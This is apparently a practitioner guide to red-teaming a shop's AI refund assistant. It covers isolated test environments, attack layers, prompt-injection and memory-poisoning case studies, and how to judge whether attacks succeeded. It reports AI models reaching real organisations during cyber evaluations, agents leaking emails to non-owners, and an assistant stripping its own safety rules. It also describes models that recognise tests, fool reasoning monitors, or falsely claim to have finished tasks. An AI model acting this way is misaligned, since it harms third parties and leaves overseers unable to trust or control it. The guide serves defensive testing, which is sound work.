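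The operating system should enforce the block. A scaffold can inspect a tool call before running it, but if the call starts another program, the scaffold can't control what that program does. Controls in the operating system cover every program, however it started. NVIDIA also recommends a virtual machine or something similar, so that the agent doesn't share a kernel (the core of an operating system) with the host computer. A flaw in a shared kernel could let an attack reach the host.

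NVIDIA wrote this guidance for people who use coding agents at work, and testers shouldn't follow all of it. Its other mandatory measures stop an agent from writing outside its working folder or changing any configuration file. Adding these measures inside the copy could hide a flaw in the live assistant, such as a way to overwrite the file that holds the refund limit. Testers should put their own protections around the virtual machine and leave everything inside it as weak as the original.

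A blocked connection can be useful evidence. For network tests, Promptfoo suggests using a trap, a server the testers control that logs every attempt to reach it. The log should be empty when a test begins.

The testers send all logs to a separate machine, which accepts new entries from the copy but doesn't let it alter old ones. Otherwise, a successful attack or a routine reset could erase the evidence. The logs should include every message, tool call and network connection, with the run number and the time of the last reset. Promptfoo also runs some checks outside the agent's workspace and counts a missing report from them as a failure, because it means the test environment is no longer reliable.

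### Testing the isolation, taking a snapshot and resetting

Before the assistant runs for the first time, a tester logs in to the virtual machine and tries to open an ordinary website, by name and by IP address, and to reach the real payment company and the shop's office network. Each attempt should fail and appear in the log. The tester then makes a one-cent refund in the fake payment system, and someone at the shop confirms that the real account hasn't changed. This takes a few minutes, and the testers should repeat the network checks before each batch of runs.

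For cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model look for ways out of the test environment. During this search, people supervise closely, the environment has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. This would be excessive for the refund assistant, which can't run commands, but reasonable for a coding agent.

Once the isolation works, the testers take a snapshot, a saved copy of the machine's entire state, including the database and the notes. They restore it after every run, which is one complete attempt at an attack and may include several sessions. To test whether a note from Monday affects a customer on Tuesday, the testers must reset after Tuesday's session, because a reset on Monday night would delete the note. Any stub on another machine needs its own reset, or the fake payment company will still have a record of earlier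 refunds.

When the engagement ends, the testers delete the virtual machine, its snapshots and the stubs, and they cancel the model key. The rules of engagement determine how long they keep the logs.

### Why testers keep the recipe and discard the environment

Suppose the testers try the split-refund attack ten times without a reset. The first three attempts fail, but the fourth succeeds, and the assistant writes a note that customers may receive refunds in two parts. The note enters every later prompt, and the remaining six attempts succeed. The testers would report a success rate of 70%, although the attack worked in only one of the four attempts made before the note existed. An early failure could instead lower the measured rate if the assistant wrote a note describing the customer as suspicious.

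Leftover files cause similar problems. Promptfoo points out that coding agents change the folder they work in, so a canary, a weakened test or a debugging file can carry over from one test to the next. It recommends a fresh copy of the folder for each test.

An old environment also stops matching the live assistant. The shop may rewrite part of the system prompt or change the model while the copy stays the same. A successful attack on the copy then shows a weakness in a version that customers no longer use.

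Testers therefore keep the scripts that create the machine, the list of pinned versions, the stub code and the invented data. Another tester can read these files to see which parts were fake. If the shop fixes its refund check, the testers can change one version number, rebuild the environment and repeat the attack.

An assistant tested in a clean environment starts with an empty notes file, so it could behave differently from the live assistant, which may have accumulated thousands of notes. The recipe should therefore create a realistic history that every run starts from.

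### Flaws that the copy hides or invents

A crude stub can hide a flaw. If a tester replaces the order database with a stub that returns only an item, a price and a date, the prompt will no longer contain the delivery instructions that customers type. Any attack through those instructions will fail in the test environment, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the live assistant is safe from it.

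A stub can also make a test show a flaw that the real system doesn't have. A payment stub that accepts every request will pay two 90-euro refunds on a 100-euro order, but a real payment company would probably refuse to return more than the customer paid. The same attack might still work on a 200-euro order, because the two refunds total less than the payment. The tester should build the stub from the payment company's documentation and from recorded replies, including refusals. Many payment companies also offer a test mode that moves no money, and the tester can compare the stub with it if the company's terms allow.

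A result is also weaker when the test environment lacks something the request refers to. Promptfoo gives the example of a request to open an archive that isn't there. If the agent agrees, the tester learns that it was willing to proceed, but not whether it would have completed the harmful action.

Some findings result from how testers set up the harness. They may have switched off staff approvals to save time, or given the copy's account more access than the live agent's account has. Promptfoo recommends sorting failures by cause, such as a bad choice by the model, a sandbox that allowed too much, or contamination from an earlier test. Each cause has a different remedy, and contamination only requires repeating the test.

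The risk is greater when an AI agent does the testing. PentesterLab's *Reward hacking, shrinking harnesses, LLM-first SAST and agents that cheat* (2026), which discusses an account by the security firm Securifera, warns that an agent told to prove an attack may quietly change the target's configuration or use information that a real attacker wouldn't have. PentesterLab advises enforcing the attacker's starting position outside the prompt and reproducing every successful attack from that position. For the refund assistant, a person would restore the snapshot, repeat the attack with only a customer's email account, and compare the relevant settings with the live assistant's.

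### Isolation that was assumed but absent

In 2026, several AI companies discovered that their models had reached real organisations from test environments that should have had no internet access. The companies were running capability evaluations, which measure how well a model can carry out a cyberattack. In these evaluations, testers tell the model to break into a fictional company and turn off some of the safeguards used in the public version.

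Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic started the review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. In six of the runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in total. The internet connection was open, so the Claude models didn't need to escape.

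Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers, built the environment used in the evaluations. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it on. The prompts also didn't limit where the models could search. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the evaluations, and monitoring the evaluations live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything.

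Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the review's initial search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a second mistake. Irregular's engineers invented a company name for one evaluation and believed it matched no real business, but their check missed a little-known website with the same name. Such a check can also go out of date, because people register new names all the time.

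Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, 100 runs would have had at most about a 1% chance of producing an incident. A tester who tried to open a website from inside the environment would have found the open connection on the first attempt. Testers should therefore check isolation directly rather than infer it from an agent's good behaviour.

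Other companies had been using the same evaluator. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in an outside service. In September, Google acknowledged that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* explains that this test also combined unintended internet access with an invented company that had the same name as a real one.

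Irregular says the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue as Anthropic's first one, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence of how common such errors are. It also traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Irregular and Anthropic agree that internet access was available by mistake.

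Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now expects partners that run cybersecurity evaluations to block internet access by default and verify the block before every evaluation. Each prompt has to state what is in scope as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim that may be false, such as "You do not have internet access". A monitor also has to follow each run live and, if the model goes out of scope, alert a person and end the exercise.

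Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual review of models' actions and set up a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. It also plans to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers and to check invented names again before each run. Google's vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, confirmed that Irregular had changed its testing processes, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*.

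The refund assistant is much less likely to break into a stranger's computer, because nobody tells it to attack anything, its model keeps the provider's safeguards, and its tools can't run programs. But the setup errors are just as relevant to it. A copy with a real payment key or a working outgoing mailbox could cause harm just by doing its normal job, and an invented customer's email address could belong to a real person.

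Anthropic's advice to put the scope in the prompt fits the shop's test less well, because the shop wants to know how its assistant behaves with the prompt it uses for real customer emails. Promptfoo similarly warns against adding safety reminders to a test request. The shop's testers should leave the assistant's prompt unchanged and rely on the network block and the live monitor. If they use an AI tool to carry out the attacks, they can state the scope in that tool's prompt.

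### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test. In the copy of the refund assistant, these signs might include a customer called "Test User", orders numbered from 1, or a payment system that replies instantly and never fails. The model could then be more careful than usual, which would make the assistant look safer than it is, or less careful, because a fake refund harms nobody.

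Anthropic's later assessment of its incidents provides evidence of the second effect. The company simulated the most worrying incident, which had involved Claude Mythos 5. That model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took the action only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems.

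In the original incidents, some of the models made the opposite mistake and described the real internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted these statements as a sign of what the models believed, but it has since withdrawn that claim. When its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and altered the evidence to make the surroundings look more real, the model's behaviour barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, though it still believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

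A tester therefore can't rely on a model's remarks about whether it is in a test. Automated monitors may make the same mistake. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which examines a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing was real. This is a good reason to record network connections and tool calls as well as the model's text.

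A better approach is to vary the clues, as Anthropic did in its reruns. The shop's testers could send the same attack to two versions of the copy, one with plausible names and order histories and one with obviously artificial ones. If the success rates differ clearly, they should report both and give more weight to the rate from the realistic version. If the rates are similar, both versions might still seem artificial to the model.

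Realism and isolation can conflict. Internet standards reserve some domain names, such as example.com, for documentation, so an email to an invented customer at one of them can't reach a real business. But a model may well recognise the name as fake. The shop could instead use addresses on a domain it owns, which look ordinary and belong to nobody else. Irregular faces a harder version of this problem. It argues that some evaluations need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet.

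### Ready-made platforms

The shop may not have to write every stub itself. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) presents simulated versions of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and its code is public. An agent connects to the simulated services through MCP, and each tool has the same name, description, inputs and reply format as the original or a widely used community version. The services keep track of changes, so a payment made in one step still exists in the next. Testers can reset them to any saved state and run many copies at once.

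Chen and colleagues contrast this with older platforms. They criticise AgentDojo and AgentHarm for using artificial tools with fixed outputs, and describe SHADE-Arena and Petri as more interactive but highly simplified. They consider RedTeamCUA and SafeArena more realistic, but say they cover few environments and often lack flexible resets. Chen and colleagues made a competing platform, but their point about fixed outputs matters for the shop. A payment tool that always gives the same reply can't show whether an earlier refund affects a later one, so it can't be used to test the split-refund hypothesis.

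The platform comes with 6,682 tasks, of which 3,876 are attacks. In one attack, which resembles the refund assistant's work, an agent with access to email, customer records and PayPal has to answer a customer's request, and an outsider's email falsely implies that someone has already agreed to a $2,500 payment. The platform checks the state of the simulated services to decide whether an attack has succeeded.

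Attacks by an outsider who plants instructions in material the agent uses had success rates from 17.7% against OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 to 55.7% against Google's agent software with Gemini 3 Pro. (The paper's text calls Claude Code, at 25.2%, the most robust agent, but its results table gives the lower figure for OpenClaw.) Email and messaging services were more vulnerable than financial ones. Success rates also depended on the agent software. With GPT-5.2, these attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's agent software and 35.6% in OpenClaw.

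Chen and colleagues selected attacks that worked on a different agent, which used GPT-5.1, and reused them unchanged. The rates therefore measure how well attacks transfer between agents. An attacker who adapted to a particular agent might succeed more often.

Building all this took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months and cost about $120,000 in model fees. The shop needs only a mailbox and a payment company, and it could borrow the platform's versions of both if its assistant supports MCP. It would still have to connect its own scaffold, with its own prompt, permission check and notes, because testing one of the platform's standard agents would not test the shop's own refund assistant.

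## Choosing which layer of the agent to attack

With a safe copy of the refund assistant running, the testers have to decide where to start. They have three hypotheses and a limited number of days, and the assistant has more parts than they can test thoroughly. Dividing the assistant into attack layers, the parts an attack can target, makes the options easier to compare.

### The six layers

An attack on the model tries to persuade it to do something its owner forbids. A customer might plead with the refund assistant until it agrees to refund a kettle bought five years ago. An attack on incoming content uses indirect prompt injection, for example through the delivery instructions in an order record. An attack on tools and permissions exploits the actions the model can request, or gaps in the checks on those requests.

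Memory is whatever the agent stores and reads again later. Identity covers how the agent establishes who it is dealing with, and whose authority it acts under. Infrastructure is the servers, software libraries, passwords and network connections that any program might depend on.

| Layer | What the attacker must control | What success looks like | Smallest useful test harness | Where the main repair belongs |
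|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Their own messages to the agent | The model agrees to something its instructions forbid | Real model with stubbed services | Model |
| Incoming content | Something the agent will read, such as an email or web page | The agent follows an instruction in that material | Real model with stubbed services | Code that limits what the agent can do after reading it, and the model |
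| Tools and permissions | The details of a tool call, usually by influencing the model | A call runs although the owner's rules forbid it | One function, called directly | Code or configuration |
| Memory | Text that the agent will store | The text changes what the agent does in a later session | Scripted model replies to follow the text, then the real model to see its effect | Code |
| Identity | A name, address or account that the agent accepts as proof | The agent gives the attacker another person's rights | One function if code checks identity, the real model if the model judges it | Code |
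| Infrastructure | A file, request or command that reaches ordinary software | The attacker reaches data or machines outside the agent's tools | Full copy on a virtual machine | Configuration and software updates |

Testers can sometimes exclude an attack by checking what it requires. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, gives two preconditions for an attack through a tool: the agent must have the tool, and the model must control the details of the call. The testers have already ruled out redirecting a refund to another card because it fails the second condition. The survey also describes the risk of credentials that allow more than the agent needs. The shop's payment key works for any amount, so an attacker who stole it through the infrastructure could bypass the 100-euro check.

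The shop can make most of these repairs itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, lists established controls for companies that deploy agents, including sandboxes, minimal access rights, monitoring, and checks on inputs and outputs. The shop can't retrain a model that is vulnerable to pleading, but it can report the problem to the provider, switch models, or write code that limits the damage.

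Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, instead divides agents into seven layers, with separate ones for cooperation between agents, outside suppliers, and governance. The refund assistant works alone, so its testers lose little by leaving out the cooperation layer, but a company with a team of agents would need it. Chu also argues that a control in one layer can't detect an attack in another. Even if that is right, a control can limit an attack without detecting it, as the refund check does when it sends a 900-euro refund to staff.

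### A rule for ordering the work

Testers can rank possible attacks by whether the assumed attacker can reach the layer, how much harm a successful attack would do, and how much effort the test takes. Reachability comes first because it can rule out many attacks at once. For instance, the shop's threat model excludes attacks that need a staff account. The testers then start with the most harmful of the remaining attacks, and use effort to choose between attacks of similar harm. If a test takes only a few minutes, they may as well run it immediately.

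*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team, also recommends starting with the possible harm and working backwards to the routes an attacker might take, because this is more likely to produce findings that matter in practice. The harm depends heavily on the product. A failure in the same model would be much more serious in a product that summarises patient records than in one that helps with creative writing.

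Microsoft's testers also consider the model's capabilities. A small model that can't decode an encoded instruction won't follow it, so there's no point testing that attack on it. More capable models may be easier to attack in some ways. In Microsoft's Phi-3 series, the larger models were generally better at following users' instructions, which may have made them more susceptible to malicious ones.

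Attacks through incoming content often rank highly because they are easy to reach and test. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 85 papers, found that attacks on an agent's input typically require only ordinary access to a model, not a complete agent. It acknowledges that research focuses more on these attacks, partly because datasets for testing them appeared earlier. The large number of papers about them is therefore poor evidence that a particular agent's memory or identity checks are safer.

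For the refund assistant, the rule gives this order:

| Order | Hypothesis | Layers | Who can reach it | Harm | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer who quotes a stranger's order number receives details of the purchase | Identity, tools and permissions | Anyone who can send an email and guess an order number | Loss of other customers' privacy, which the shop can't undo | About 50 runs with the real model |
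| 2 | Two 90-euro refunds on one order avoid staff approval | Tools and permissions | A customer with an order worth at least 180 euros | Loss of money, probably limited to what the customer paid | Minutes for the permission check, then about 50 runs with the real model |
| 3 | One customer's email changes how the assistant treats another customer | Incoming content, memory | Anyone who can send an email | Uncertain, but could affect every later customer | About 50 runs of at least two sessions each |

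A dishonest customer can reach all three weaknesses, so the testers should rank them by harm. The order lookup comes first because it could expose any customer, whereas the split refund probably costs the shop at most the price of the attacker's own orders. The testers can still call the permission check on the first day.

The notes hypothesis is harder to rank. If an old note can change only the tone of a reply, the harm is slight. If it can make the assistant disclose orders, one email could cause a series of leaks. The testers can learn which is more likely by writing a note into the copy by hand and watching what the assistant does. If it discloses orders, the hypothesis moves to the top of the list, and the testers next check whether an email can create such a note.

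### Comet: several routes to one goal

The AI company Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. The audit took place in April 2025, and Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* described it in February 2026. Comet has an AI assistant in a sidebar that can read the current page, look through the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would.

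The testers first divided the product into two trust zones, areas within which all data is trusted equally. One was the user's computer, with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data. The other was Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions. The testers then looked for tools that moved data between the zones, and found that the assistant could fetch web pages, control the browser and search the browser history. The browser was often logged in to the user's accounts, so an attacker who could steer these tools might read private pages and send their contents elsewhere.

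Every attack had the same goal. The user would ask the assistant to summarise a page that the attacker had written, and the user's Gmail messages would end up on the attacker's server. The testers reached this goal with four families of technique:

- instructions that claimed to explain how to summarise the page
- fake security checks
- text that imitated system instructions
- text that imitated a request from the user

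Several attacks combined two of these. In one, the first page falsely claimed that the user had given permission to share private data, and the second page relied on that claim.

Another attack contained a fake warning in which the testers had accidentally misspelled several words. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognized the warning as fake and ignored it. Trail of Bits concludes that the attack needed the misspellings to work, but doesn't explain why or say how many times it tried each version, so the difference may be partly due to chance. If the testers had spelled everything correctly from the start, they might have dismissed an attack that could work. A failed attempt at this layer may therefore be due more to its exact wording than to the agent's security.

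The attacker controlled only a web page, which belongs to the incoming-content layer, but the serious harm came from other layers, which let the assistant open Gmail with the user's login and send data to any website. Trail of Bits recommends treating system instructions, user requests and outside content as separate levels of trust, and giving an agent only the permissions its job requires. Limiting permissions helps even if the model fails to keep those levels apart, because an agent can't use an account it has no access to, whatever text a web page contains.

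### How weaknesses combine

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes such attacks more generally, using a more detailed model with four trust zones: the agent's conversation, the servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the rest of the internet. It sorts unwanted movements of data between these zones into four classes of trust-zone violation. The paper draws on audits of several browsers, which it doesn't name because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure.

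| Class | In a browser agent | Nearest equivalent in the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Untrusted text enters the conversation | A customer's email enters the prompt |
| Context in | Private data from a website enters the conversation | The lookup tool adds an order to the prompt |
| Reverse context in | Data from the conversation changes something on a website or in the browser | The model's request changes a record in the payment system |
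| Context out | Data from the conversation leaves in an outside request | A reply carries order details to the sender |

An injection alone can plant false information in the conversation. If the agent can also send outside requests, the attacker can steal the conversation's contents, and if it can bring in private data from other websites, the attacker can steal that too. The Comet attacks needed all three. In one test that combined an injection with "reverse context in", a malicious page made the agent log the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might then enter private information.

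The owner can often stop a combined attack by blocking one of its steps. Trail of Bits suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins, so that the tools can't fetch private data. However, the agent then can't help with sites that require a login, and that help is a large part of its appeal.

A less restrictive proposal extends to agents the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops one website from reading another's data. An agent that has read no outside material could send requests anywhere. After reading from one site, it could contact only that site, and after reading from several, it could contact none, because nobody could tell which of them had influenced the model. The shop's scaffold could similarly allow a reply to include order details only if the order belongs to the recipient.

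Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports on a year of tests against deployed agents. The red team often attacked through incoming content and memory together. Injection through outside content was the most reliable way in, and a single success could place text in the agent's memory that carried over into later sessions. An attack on the refund assistant might use one email to store a false note that a customer has proved their identity, and a later email to exploit it.

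Microsoft's testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. Sometimes they sent so many requests that reviewers got used to agreeing. In other tests they split a harmful action into steps, none of which clearly needed review. The split-refund hypothesis follows the same pattern. Microsoft describes the frequencies only in words, such as "very high", so a tester can use its findings to choose what to try but not to predict how often it will work.

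Combined attacks are harder to diagnose. *A Safety and Security Framework* (2025) warns that interactions between an agent's components can hide the root cause of a failure. Testers can reduce this problem by testing one link at a time and supplying the earlier links by hand, as with the handwritten note. If the assistant ignores a note they wrote themselves, the testers have little reason to spend days trying to create one by email.

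### Agents of Chaos: twenty testers and no fixed route

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) took a much less structured approach in *Agents of Chaos*. They invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break a group of agents, and let the researchers choose their own targets. The six main agents ran in OpenClaw, four with Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, stored memories and access to Discord. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions.

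Each agent had an owner, and the testers usually approached it as someone other than its owner. Shapira and colleagues present eleven case studies of failures and five attempts that the agents resisted. One of the eleven took place after the two-week test period ended.

In one case study, a researcher who didn't own the agent claimed to be short of time and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent gave the researcher 124 records with senders, subjects and message numbers. Most of the records had nothing to do with the researcher. When the researcher asked for the messages themselves, the agent sent the text of nine unrelated emails.

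In another test, the team created a fictional owner and put an invented US Social Security number, bank account number and medical details in the owner's emails. The agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number. When a researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent forwarded it with all the private details. A tester who had tried only the direct request might have concluded that the agent protected private data. The refusal depended on the wording of the request, and the setup had no tool restrictions to stop the forwarding. A rule in code allowing only the owner to receive the owner's email would have covered both requests.

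Other failures involved several layers. One researcher persuaded an agent to store a link to a set of rules for running its Discord server. The researcher could still edit the rules and later added harmful instructions. The agent followed them, removed people from the server and, without anyone asking, shared the link with another agent. Anyone inspecting the agent's memory would have found only an ordinary link, since the harmful text was on an outside website. To find such an attack, testers have to follow every stored link to its source and check who can edit it.

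The agents resisted five of the attempts. They refused to pass malicious messages to other agents, forge an email's sender, or edit stored emails directly. They also rejected a false claim that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, but they checked it by asking the supposedly stolen Discord account whether it was genuine, a test a real impostor could have passed. In the fifth case, one agent refused to move a file and another complied, then became more cautious after the first agent warned it.

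Shapira and colleagues didn't try to measure failure rates and didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. Their agents also had far broader permissions than the refund assistant. The study therefore shows that these failures can happen, but the shop can't use it to estimate how likely they are.

### When to leave a layer

*Agents of Chaos* also shows how easily testers can give up too soon. Several researchers tried to impersonate an agent's owner and failed. One changed a Discord display name to match the owner's, but the agent noticed that the user ID was different. In a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation, it accepted the false name. It then followed instructions to delete its memory files and give the impostor administrative access.

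The new attempt worked because the researcher had changed the situation. Testers should likewise try changing the situation, as well as the wording, before they leave a layer. For the refund assistant's identity checks, they could start a new session, use a different email address, or quote an order from another customer. Once they can think only of new phrasings, their time is probably better spent on another layer.

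Setting a limit in advance also helps, such as one day or 50 attempts per layer. The limit matters most for the model and incoming content, because testers can always try another wording. Checks in code have a clearer stopping point. If the refund check has four possible outcomes, testers can move on with some confidence once they have examined and triggered each one. For the other layers, they should record what they tried and how often, and avoid calling those layers secure.

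Testers should return to a layer they have left if they learn something useful from another. In many of the most damaging attacks in Microsoft's 2026 tests, the testers first had to extract details of the agent's tools or structure, often by simply asking for them. A tester without the source code who learns the name of a hidden tool this way has good reason to test the permissions layer again.

The attacker's costs can also help testers decide when to stop. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes the practical aim of security as making an attack cost more than it is worth. If one improper 90-euro refund takes three days of work, most dishonest customers won't bother. But if the same email works on every order, those three days can yield hundreds of refunds, and the testers should continue.

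### A consumer assistant, from chat window to server

Practitioners writing on Mondaq describe taking over a consumer assistant through its chat window and reaching its infrastructure. The assistant could run system commands as an ordinary feature, so the testers began with a powerful tool. Its designers had also configured it to be resourceful. When its limited permissions blocked one route to the outside network, it tried others until one worked, which saved the testers much of the effort.

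The assistant's safety rules were in text files that its account could change, and the testers removed the rules. They gained root access (full administrative control) to the environment behind the chat window, where they collected credentials, private keys and details of the internal network. They also had the assistant write a plan for further attacks and a message designed to hijack another user's agent. They didn't carry out the plan, and they describe the message only as a proof of concept. Their report is therefore stronger evidence that they controlled the assistant's environment than that other users were in danger.

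The account names no product, so readers can't check it, and its authors sell tests of this kind. The law firm ZwillGen published a version of *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) on its own website on 16 July and updated it on 28 August. This version no longer contains the story of the root-level takeover and instead describes patterns from several assessments. ZwillGen doesn't explain the change. It is safest to treat the takeover as an illustration of how an attack can move through the layers.

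ZwillGen's revised article is useful for choosing repairs because it separates ordinary software flaws, unsafe model behaviour, faults in how the scaffold coordinates its steps, and design choices that affect security. A vulnerable server needs a software fix, while a model that never stops trying may need further training. Design choices are harder to assign to one layer. A household assistant that can run any command may be working as its designers intended, and the best repair may be to remove that ability.

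### Should testers attack the system or the model?

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* argues that red teams should attack complete systems. The model is usually only one component, and an attack that works on it alone may fail in the finished product. Testers who focus on the model can also miss flaws in databases, input filters and other ordinary software. Some research attacks use a model's internal parameters to calculate the most effective input, which requires a lot of computing power and access that most commercial products don't offer. Microsoft's testers found that simple handwritten prompts often worked as well or better.

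Two of their operations support the argument. In one, they used prompt injection to find a system's internal functions, got the system to write a program that called those functions, and ran the program to extract private data. In the other, they found that a video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. A specially made video file could make the application contact internal parts of the network. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. Testing only the model would not have revealed this flaw, because the attack didn't depend on the model.

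The main objection is that a weakness in a model can recur in every product that uses it. A mistake in the shop's refund check affects one shop, but a model that follows instructions hidden in emails can cause trouble in thousands of agents. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) calls the model an agent's primary attack surface. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the AI industry, argues that deployers can limit an agent's autonomy but will struggle to fully resolve problems that come from the model's design. Shapira and colleagues separate failures that better engineering could fix from more fundamental ones, and they count prompt injection among the fundamental ones.

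Microsoft's paper accepts much of this. It advises developers to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output, and it encourages red teams to look for both model-level and system-level weaknesses. It disagrees mostly about where to spend limited time.

A shared weakness also doesn't cause the same harm everywhere. In the comparison by Bai and colleagues, attacks on one model succeeded more than four times as often in one scaffold as in another. The model's provider has good reason to study the weakness in isolation, because one improvement could help every customer. The shop can't make that improvement, and after a few successful injections it learns little from finding more. Its testers will usually learn more by assuming that an email can fool the model and checking what the rest of the system then allows.

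This approach doesn't work for decisions that only the model makes. No code in the refund assistant can check whether a kettle arrived cracked. For refunds of up to 100 euros, the shop relies on the model to question an implausible story, so its testers still need to find out how easily a dishonest customer can persuade the model to pay.

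## Running the attacks and deciding whether they worked

The testers begin with their top hypothesis, that a customer can get details of a stranger's purchase by quoting the order number. No code blocks the lookup, so the outcome depends on whether the model requests it and includes the details in its reply.

### One test cycle

Before the first run, the testers write down the hypothesis and the result that would count against it. They plan 40 runs and predict that at least one reply will contain details from the stranger's order. They also choose an oracle, the rule or program used to decide whether an attack succeeded. Their oracle searches the stub mailbox for canaries, which are made-up words placed in the stranger's order. The name, the item and the delivery instructions each contain a different canary, because if only the delivery instructions had one, the oracle would miss a reply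 that disclosed only the name.

The cycle then has five steps:

1. Check the oracle by hand. A tester puts a canary in a reply to the wrong customer, which the oracle should flag, and another in a reply to the right customer, which it should ignore.
2. Run the harmless task. A customer asks about their own order, and the assistant should answer correctly.
3. Restore the snapshot and run the attack, an email that quotes the stranger's order number.
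4. Inspect the mailbox, the log of lookups, the notes and the fake payments, however reassuring the reply sounds.
5. Change one thing and repeat from step 3.

The harmless task confirms that the assistant works in the copy and shows what happens without an attack. If old notes already cause the assistant to mix up customers in one in ten replies, the attacker's email may not be the cause of a leak during the attack. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) similarly argues that benchmarks can confirm an outcome without showing what information the agent used to reach it.

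The way an attack fails often suggests what to change in step 5. If the model never requested the lookup, the tester can change the reason the customer gives for asking. If the model looked up the order but left the details out of its reply, the tester can change the question. A tester who changes both at once won't know which change mattered.

### Choosing an oracle

| Oracle | What it examines | How it can report a false success | How it can miss a real one |
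|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | The final message | The assistant confirms a refund that it never made | The assistant apologises for being unable to help after the payment has gone through |
| A model acting as judge | The trace, or part of it | Confident wording persuades the judge | The judge takes a harmful tool call for routine work |
| A rule over the trace | Particular words or tool calls | The rule counts a refund request that the payment company later rejects | The harm comes through a tool that the rule doesn't cover |
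| A check of the system's state | Files, database, sent mail or network log | Something remains from an earlier run | The effect appears later or somewhere the check doesn't look |

The agent's own report is the weakest of these, because the model can write that it has issued a refund whether or not the payment tool ran. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, each with an automatic check of the final database. In 47% of the failed retail tasks and 45% of the failed airline tasks, the agent claimed to have completed an action that hadn't happened. That is about one in ten of all retail conversations. Advani identified the claims by matching phrases, and human labels agreed with the result in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

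The share was only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that such checks may discourage false claims, but says testing this would require more environments of the same type.

Other kinds of agent make similar errors. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) asked agents running on twelve different models to review sets of files, then compared their final reports with the tool-call records. The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs, even though seeing one distinctive line of a file counted as covering it. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap in its report. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy tasks, 32% of clear claims of completion came from runs that hadn't reached every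 required outcome. Some agents in *Agents of Chaos* also reported finishing tasks when the state of their systems showed otherwise.

Most of these agents weren't under attack. In a red-team test, an agent's report of its actions may be even less reliable, because an attacker who can influence the actions may also be able to influence the report.

### Models as judges

A second language model can read the trace and judge whether the attack worked. Testers may need this when no simple rule can recognise the outcome, such as an insulting reply.

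Advani tested five judge models with five different prompts on the customer-service conversations. No combination scored above 0.65 AUROC, even when the judge received the full task specification. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation of false successes from real ones. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as proof of success, but removing that message, or all of the agent's prose, didn't solve the problem.

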